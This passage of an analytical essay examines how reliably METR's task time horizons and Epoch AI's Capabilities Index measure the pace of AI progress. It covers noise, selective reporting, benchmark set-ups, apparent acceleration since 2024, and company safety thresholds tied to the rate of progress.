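where t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so a model has a 50% chance on tasks as long as its horizon.

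A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons means that the horizons double at regular intervals. They grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, which is nearly 12 doublings. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. To get the interval, they redrew the tasks and runs at random 10,000 times and repeated the whole calculation each time.

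### A factor of two in one model

METR (2026) published new estimates in January from an enlarged set of 228 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729, so the top of the interval is more than four times the bottom. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161, so the top is only one and a half times the bottom.

The trend has a narrower error bar because the series spans many doublings. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate that is double the true value is off by one doubling, whether the model's true horizon is two minutes or two hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling, which is large for one model but small compared with a rise of 12 doublings.

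Suppose 13 models come out at half-year intervals over six years, their true horizons double every six months, and METR measures the newest model's horizon at twice its true value. The newest model is 3 years from the middle of the series, and the squared distances from the middle add up to 45.5, so under the slope formula the error adds 3/45.5, or 0.07, to the true slope of 2 doublings a year. The measured doubling time falls from 6.0 months to 5.8. The same error on the middle model would not change the doubling time.

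The table shows the same calculation for shorter series. The figures in the last column apply if every horizon has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling.

| Length of series | Models | Doublings | Doubling time if the newest horizon is twice too high | 95% range from errors in all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 13 | 12 | 5.8 months | 5.6 to 6.5 months |
| 2 years | 5 | 4 | 5.0 months | 4.6 to 8.7 months |
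| 1 year | 3 | 2 | 4.0 months | 3.5 to 20 months |

METR's actual interval for the long series is wider, at roughly 19% either side instead of 7%, probably because the errors are not independent. Estimates for models with similar horizons depend on the same tasks of about that length. If those tasks happen to be easy, several neighbouring estimates rise together, so a dozen models have fewer than a dozen independent errors.

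### Little room for lucky runs

METR runs the tests itself, so a developer can't send it the best of several results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try a new model on a small separate set of tasks, where they choose the software that lets it use tools. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set and use all the runs. Reviewers also check suspicious successes for cheating. METR's policy is to publish any estimate it can stand behind once the model is public.

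Chance variation between runs also matters less than on a test such as AIME, because a model tends to either always succeed or always fail on a given task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models. If each run succeeded independently with the probability given by the curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Most of the noise therefore comes from which tasks METR has, so running a model again removes little of it.

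METR changed its testing software in January, which gives a rough check on how much the software affects measured horizons. METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software. The horizon of o3 was 116 minutes with one and 119 with the other, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57. On the older tasks, which included fewer long ones, some models' horizons changed more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, or 0.4 doublings.

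The choice of models can still introduce selection bias. METR has limited capacity and warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In mid-2026, it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Of the 14 models in the January revision, only the 11 that METR classed as state of the art counted towards the trend. If METR bases that label on measured horizons, the trend is partly a series of record highs, and a model is more likely to be included if its horizon was overestimated by chance.

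This could distort the trend only slightly, though. Suppose the early models had no rivals, and every recent one was the luckiest of five equally good models whose errors were independent, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. On average, the luckiest of five overshoots by 1.16 standard deviations, which would inflate the end of the series by about 0.6 doublings, or 5% of a 12-doubling rise. Even that assumption is extreme, since rivals attempt the same tasks and share most of their errors.

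Differences in how much effort METR put into each model could matter as much. In the original study, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time getting good results from o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much less on the other models. GPT-3 was no longer available, so METR tested a later substitute and plotted it at GPT-3's release date. An error in one of these early points affects the slope as much as an equally large error at the recent end of the trend.

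### Errors that the models share

METR tests every model on the same tasks, using the same human completion times and scoring rules. Kwa and colleagues argue that this makes the slope of the trend more reliable than any single horizon, because an easy set of tasks raises all the horizons. If every measured horizon is twice its true value, for example, each point on the logarithmic chart moves up by one doubling and the doubling time is still correct.

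An error that shifts all the horizons also changes forecasts less than an error in the doubling time. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one month of human work 4.8 years after o1's release. If all horizons were really half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

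An error that changes with the length of the task is different. Suppose the human times are right for short tasks but too long for long ones, so that the measured horizon is proportional to the true horizon raised to a power γ greater than 1. Then

log₂(measured horizon) = γ × log₂(true horizon) + constant

and the measured slope is γ times the true slope. With γ at 1.2, a true doubling time of 240 days would come out as 200.

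Kwa and colleagues found such an error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks come with estimates of how long a fix would take an engineer who already knows the code. METR asked contractors who didn't know the code to try four tasks labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, and they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But two tasks labelled as one to four hours took the contractors two to three hours. METR explained when it announced the results that getting to know the code takes up a larger share of the time on a short task than on a long one.

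The labels therefore made the horizons of weak models too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 on SWE-bench Verified. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about 70 days from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. This kind of distortion is clearly large enough to matter, although the labels may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks differed as well as the timings.

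Measured horizons also depend on which people METR times. On METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the staff who maintained the code. If that ratio were constant, horizons measured in staff time would be much shorter but would double just as fast. The ratio may not be constant, though there are only a few cases to judge from. Contractors were 14 to 19 times slower on three problems that took the staff five minutes, and about 5.5 times slower on one that took the staff 20 minutes. The contractor's fix for that longer problem was also poor.

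### How much the choices matter

METR varied several parts of the method. Requiring success 80% of the time instead of 50% made horizons four to six times shorter, but the doubling time barely changed, from 207 days to 204. Weighting groups of similar tasks differently also had little effect. Giving partial credit roughly doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, to nearly two hours. Kwa and colleagues think partial credit also exaggerates the slope of the trend, because the tasks that allow it tend to be long.

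Kwa and colleagues also scored the tasks for "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a mistake that the model can't undo. Models did worse on messier tasks. But among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. This gives some reassurance that the trend applies to real work, though no task scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and they would give writing a good research paper at least 9.

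*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis published under a pseudonym, focused on the human timings. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, even when it is based on a few attempts or a guess. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the intervals for single models by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

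That analysis could not address one problem. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, its time estimates for those tasks would be too short relative to the easy ones, and the trend would be too flat. Averaging only successful attempts, as METR does, may have a similar effect, because people fail more often on long tasks. Kwa and colleagues say they may have underestimated the pace of improvement for this reason.

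### What changed with the tasks

For the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. Changing the tasks tested the trend more severely than changing the statistics would have. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, from 195.8 days to 196.5. But METR reused its earlier estimates for the three oldest models instead of retesting them, and those estimates have the most influence on the long-run trend line.

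The doubling time since 2023 changed more, from 165 days to 131. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, a pattern that an error varying with task length would produce. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Switching from the old tasks to the new ones therefore widened the gap between these two models from 4.0 doublings to 5.9.

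METR considers the new set better overall, but thinks it probably comes from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measures a slightly different trend. The new figure of 131 days lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so the January horizons are not its latest estimates for these models.

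### Has progress sped up since 2024?

Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that o3 was well above the long-run trend. In the January revision, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones, about half the long-run doubling time or less. METR gave no confidence interval for either.

Estimates of the doubling time over short windows have varied widely. For models released in 2024 alone, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days using all tasks and about three months when they left out the shortest ones. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to the time of writing, and treated the difference cautiously.

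The measured doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. On the new tasks, the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. A trend that begins in 2024 therefore starts after a period of slow growth. The horizon doubled about every 93 days from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, but about every 151 days if the trend starts with the original GPT-4.

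METR measured 64-fold growth in the time horizon between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, the horizon would have grown about 7-fold, so the measured growth would have to be 9 times too large for there to have been no speed-up. If the comparison starts from the original GPT-4, it would have to be only 2.8 times too large. A 9-fold error is hard to believe, but a 2.8-fold error is possible, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Growth since 2024 has probably been faster than the long-run average, but the evidence isn't enough to establish a doubling time as exact as 89 days or that the faster pace will last.

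The error bars are wider for the newest models. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. When a model solves nearly everything, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That model came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 5.3 hours. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no progress to more than three and a half doublings between the two models. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, and by May METR was warning on its website that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

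Another criticism is that a tenfold increase in task length doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI from the models' results, and compared this with how long the task takes humans. The two rise together over most of the range, but tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizons of models from 2023 and 2024 passed through the 2-to-30-minute range, so part of their growth may reflect a modest gain in ability.

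However, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the models' abilities directly, without converting them to human time, and after rescaling, the estimates looked almost identical to METR's points. They don't dispute the exponential growth. So the flat stretch is a reason to be careful about what a particular tenfold jump means, but it doesn't seem to create the upward bend in METR's chart. It also ends at half an hour, well below the horizons of the leading models of 2025. Nguyen and Fithian can't rule out another flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than the current ones.

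Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability* and argues that no measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units, so nobody can safely say that ability itself is growing exponentially or speeding up. That is a fair objection to claims about ability in general, but a doubling time for a defined set of tasks can be right or wrong regardless of how much ability each doubling adds. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

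Work inside AI companies may follow a different trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR says its tasks are cleaner than real work and its horizons resemble what a new hire could do, so a large constant gap would be unsurprising and would not change the doubling time. But Naam also reports that the gap is widening and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations. The extrapolated figures are not METR's own measurements, and four months is a very short window, so the comparison gives some reason to doubt that the trend applies to real work but does not establish the rate there.

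METR has since tried to raise the limit of its tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

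## The Epoch Capabilities Index: testing a combined trend for selective reporting

METR built its own tasks because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. The research group Epoch AI instead combines existing benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers far more models and subjects than METR's time horizon. But selective reporting can affect the index in more ways, because some of its scores come from tests that Epoch didn't run and companies know which benchmarks attract attention.

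### One scale for 38 benchmarks

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below.

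The researchers know only the scores, so they use a computer to search for the values of C, D and α that reproduce them most closely. This works because the sets of benchmarks used for different models overlap. An old model may have been tested only on easy benchmarks and a new one only on hard benchmarks, but models in between were tested on some of each, and their results show how much the two kinds differ in difficulty.

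The predicted scores would not change if every C and D increased by the same amount, or if every C and D doubled and every α halved. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its α to 1.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with three or fewer scores. GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 2.65. The formula contains no dates, so newer models don't automatically get higher values. When they plotted the record-setting models against their release dates, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

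### How much the slope depends on the data

If a few unusual benchmarks were producing the trend, leaving them out would change it. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula 100 times, each time leaving out some of the benchmarks at random. The median slope was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the slopes were between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on any particular benchmark. The test would mostly miss errors that most of the benchmarks share, because a random selection would contain those errors too.

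The starting date matters more. The main analysis begins in 2023, and adding about 100 older scores lowered the slope to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46. The new slope is 24% below the main estimate and outside that estimate's confidence interval, which accounts for scatter around the line but not for the choice of period. Progress may have been slower before 2023, or the early scores may have been too sparse to place the older models accurately on the index.

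### Where selection can enter

The trend line includes only models that set a record when they came out, which favours lucky scores. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, so a little luck can change which models are included.

The live index gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. It uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 points. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They run from o1-mini (136.6 points, September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (162.5 points, June 2026). The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. The median step from one record to the next was 2.2 points, so many of the individual records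 could be due to chance.

Selection could not explain the total rise of 25.8 points. If o1-mini's score involved no luck, and Claude Fable 5 was the luckiest of five equally good models with independent errors, selection would have added 1.16 × 2, or 2.3 points, which is 9% of the rise. The real figure is probably smaller, because much of the error is common to rival models.

Later revisions of the index also affected rankings more than trends. In an earlier version, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. By September 2026, the scores were 153.1 and 153.3, reversing the models' order. The gain from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro fell by only about 5%, from 28.2 points to 26.9.

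Selection also affects the index when a model has several scores on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues kept the highest score when the settings differed. The news site Aigazine reported in 2026 that the live index had also switched to using each model's best result across all settings. As with the private versions on Chatbot Arena, the top score's lead is partly real and partly luck. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with an open-weight model, gpt-oss, its average score on one science test ranged from 74% to 80%. Results varied by about as much when the set-up stayed the same, so the best setting may have scored highest only by luck.

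Keeping the highest score would make the trend too steep if newer models had more settings to choose from than older ones. The combined index reduces this effect because the models in the paper had about seven scores each on average, so one lucky result has limited influence on a model's estimated capability. Ho and colleagues also left out agents that developers had built specifically for SWE-bench Verified, because such tuning could have produced unrepresentative scores.

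### A test for gaming

Companies might train their models for well-known benchmarks, or publish only favorable results. Either practice should make models look better on the benchmarks that companies report than on the ones they don't, so Ho and colleagues looked for such a gap.

They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it. The other benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so they limited the comparison to benchmarks from 2024 or later. They chose the nine optimized-for benchmarks and the ten others with the most results, and estimated each model's capability separately from each set. To put the two sets on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both, and they repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

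On average, models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. To see whether chance could explain this gap, the researchers divided the benchmarks at random many times and measured the difference between the two groups each time. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the real one if the division makes no difference. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

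Ho and colleagues describe 0.12 units as a sixth of a year's progress. At their main rate of 0.55 units a year, 0.12 units is closer to a fifth, or about two and a half months. A sixth would be right at the faster rate of 0.689 units a year they estimate for the period since April 2024.

Either way, a gap of this size could not have created the trend. By the slope identity, the gap affects the measured rate only if it changed over time. If it grew steadily from zero to 0.12 units over three years, it would add 0.04 units a year, or 7% of the measured rate. If it appeared all at once halfway through, it would add about 0.06 units a year, or 11%.

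There could still be a real gap despite the non-significant result, because Ho and colleagues compared only 19 benchmarks, and random divisions of so few can easily produce gaps of this size. If the random gaps follow a normal curve and the p-values count gaps in both directions, an average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of about 0.1 units. A 95% interval for the true gap would then run from about −0.07 to 0.31 units. The true gap would have to be about 0.27 units, or half a year of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true gap were at the top of the interval, gaming could have added 0.1 units a year over three years, nearly a fifth of the measured rate.

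The formula also limits what the test can detect. Suppose companies' training raises every model's results on the reported benchmarks by the same amount. The fit can account for this by lowering the difficulty of those benchmarks, leaving the models' estimated capabilities unchanged. If the boost grows in proportion to capability, a higher α can account for that too. The comparison therefore mainly detects a boost that some models received and others of similar capability did not. A gap of 0.12 would amount to only 0.04 units a year, but that isn't an upper limit on the effect of gaming.

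### Eight companies' scores on the same questions

A more direct check is to retest a company's model and compare the result with the published score. Epoch AI did this for one leading model from each of eight companies, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
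|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the eight differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. But testing each model separately can easily miss a small bias that many companies share. Six of the eight differences are positive, and the average is about 0.7 points. If published scores were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least six of eight would be too high about 14% of the time. The Mistral figure came from an outside evaluator because the company hadn't published one. Without it, six of seven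 differences are positive and the average is 1.1 points. These results are weak evidence of a small upward bias.

Epoch's test also allows for too much noise. Its standard errors are roughly what the formula √(p(1−p)/N) gives for 198 questions, even though Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark and averages the results. Most of the stated error must therefore come from which questions are on the test. The companies used the same questions, so this error affects both scores equally and cancels out of the difference. The true margin of error for each difference is smaller than the table suggests, so the test could miss real inflation. Because the questions are shared, the comparison also can't detect inflation from a favorable set of questions.

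A bias of 0.7 points would still matter little for the trend. In Epoch's own runs, scores rose nearly 30 points in ten months, from 55% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 84.5% for GPT-5.

### When the set-up changes the score

The scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not among the eight models, differed much more. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI got 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but it couldn't identify them because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

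This gap would have made progress look slower. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.1, the score rose 9.9 points in Anthropic's figures (65% to 74.9%) and 18.2 points in Epoch's (55% to 73.2%). Anthropic's score was 10 points higher than Epoch's for the older model but 1.7 points higher for the newer one, so a trend line through Anthropic's figures would show about half the progress that Epoch measured.

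A better-known disagreement concerns o3's score on FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% in December 2024, but the version it released the following April scored about 10% in Epoch's tests. Much of the gap arose because OpenAI's set-up gave the model far more computation. The model version and the set of problems also differed somewhat between the two tests.

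A larger gap appeared in 2026. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. noze's article *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the benchmark's makers as measuring 63% with their own set-up and 99% with a different harness, the software that connects the model to the test. Both results can be correct because they measure the model's performance under different set-ups, and luck could not plausibly explain a difference of 36 points.

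Measuring a trend requires scoring old and new models the same way. If an analyst plotted 63% for the previous model under the standard set-up and 99% for its successor under a special one, the line would rise even if the two were equally capable. Similarly, Epoch AI found that the choice of agent software changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15%. Keeping only the highest score can therefore favour whichever generation of models had the most effort put into its set-up.

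### Choosing benchmarks and training for them

Companies can also choose which benchmarks to mention. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found that 11 companies highlighted 231 different benchmarks across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one company's releases, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

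With so many benchmarks, a company can easily find some that make its new model look good. The counts don't show how often companies do this. Models for writing software and analysing video need different tests, and a new benchmark may appear only once because it came out at the end of the year. Still, readers comparing announcements will often find no test in common, as happened with the document search papers.

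The index has some protection against this. A benchmark that only one model has taken can't help place other models on the scale, and Epoch AI adds its own results where companies have published none. The protection is weaker if Epoch AI chooses benchmarks because they are widely used, since companies have the most reason to prepare for those.

Such preparation doesn't have to involve cheating. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish training on the test questions from training on the same kind of task. A company that expects its model to face multiple-choice science questions can give it plenty of practice on other questions of that kind. The model then scores higher than an equally capable one without the practice, even on new questions. The paper's remedy, like that of Hardt's Max Planck Institute essay, is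 to give every model equal practice.

This systematic effect is more likely than luck to distort a long-run trend, because companies have had more time to learn which tasks the popular benchmarks contain. The slope would then overstate growth in general ability, although the models really have become better at the tested tasks. Ho and colleagues' comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks should detect some of this effect, but not practice that also improves scores on the unreported ones.

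Work that doesn't resemble a benchmark provides another check on the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. A record score on the index therefore isn't a direct measure of usefulness at work. This doesn't show that the index overstates the rate of progress, because older models might have done worse on these tasks by as large a margin as they do on the index.

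### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A change in the rate of progress is harder to measure than the rate itself, because the analyst has to estimate two slopes instead of one. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with a single bend, estimated the bend's date from the data, and found it in April 2024. The record rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. With the older scores included, the rate increased about 1.7-fold in mid-2024.

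To measure this method's false alarm rate, they generated artificial data in which progress never accelerated and counted an alarm whenever the second slope exceeded the first by more than a set ratio. False alarms occurred 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. One likely reason is that the method tries many possible dates for the bend and picks the one that fits best, which is another form of selection.

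With that false-alarm rate, an alarm is only modest evidence. If an analyst initially puts the chance that the pace of progress has doubled at one in five, and the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm raises that chance to only about 40%. The historical break didn't trigger the alarm, because 1.95 is just below Ho and colleagues' twofold threshold. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

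Noise also delays the detection of real changes. In the simulations, the method usually detected a true doubling within two or three months when noise was moderate. Increasing noise from half its usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

Later evidence for the speed-up is stronger. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later scores. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of four measures, although several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The conclusion held when Epoch AI used all the main numbered releases from three companies instead of only the record-setting models, so selecting lucky records can't easily explain it.

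The fourth measure, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent training has not concentrated on the benchmark's conditions, which allow models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

With the September 2026 data, Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The lower figure depends heavily on GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. The next record, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5 almost a year later. A line through only the nine non-reasoning records after GPT-4 rises by about 11 points a year. By that estimate, reasoning models improved about 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models, rather than more than twice as fast.

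GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score were at the bottom of that range, the non-reasoning rate would be nearly 9 points a year instead of 6. Leaving GPT-4 out would overcorrect, because the slow year after its release did happen. The record has clearly risen faster since early 2024 than in the year before. It is less clear how much of the change came from reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024, about five months after the bend Ho and colleagues found.

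The newest scores fit the faster trend. The line through the reasoning models gave 167.2 points for October 22, 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 163.7 to 173.1. The next day, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, tying with Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place.

A single index can hide uneven progress across subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two subject scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. A company could therefore make its progress look faster by choosing which of these indices to publish, even if none of its scores were lucky or gamed.

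### Safety rules that depend on the rate of progress

Some AI companies have promised stricter precautions if AI begins to speed up its own development, so errors in the measured rate of progress could have practical consequences. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' rules. Anthropic's threshold requires "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", and automated research must plausibly have caused much of the increase. OpenAI's highest threshold involves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number.

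Doubling the rate of progress for one year yields 12 months of extra progress. So does a fivefold rate for three months, which yields 15 months' worth of progress in three. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months, and suggest measuring it with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

They tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores that Anthropic had calculated with its own choice of benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's models had improved by 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The new rate was 2.66 times the old one, well below five times but above the doubling in Anthropic's own rule.

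Noise in the scores makes that ratio uncertain. Recent scores on the public index have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores used here do too, and their errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Over 134 days, that gives the ratio a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 3.6, even if the baseline is exactly right. Noise can't explain why the ratio is below five, but the rate may not have doubled.

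Noise distorts short comparisons more than long ones. If progress continued at the old rate of 16.4 points a year, with the same noise, two models released a month apart would appear to show at least a doubled rate about 31% of the time. The chance falls to about 7% for models three months apart and to practically zero for models a year apart. Reacting to each new release would therefore produce many false alarms. Waiting a year would avoid them, but the response might come too late.

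The choice of baseline can matter even more than the noise. Anterola and colleagues note that the baseline could cover 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. Their figure of 16.4 points a year comes from a period when progress was already fast. Against the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for non-reasoning models, Claude Mythos Preview's rate would be about seven times the baseline and would cross the proposed threshold. The two versions of the index aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't show that the model crossed it. But a company that could choose its baseline after seeing the scores could often determine whether its model crossed the threshold.

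In November 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that evaluators had found that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Whether such a finding meets Anthropic's threshold depends on the baseline, the length of the period and how much of the increase came from automated research. Capability scores can help with the first two, but they can't separate the effect of automation from that of more staff or computing power.
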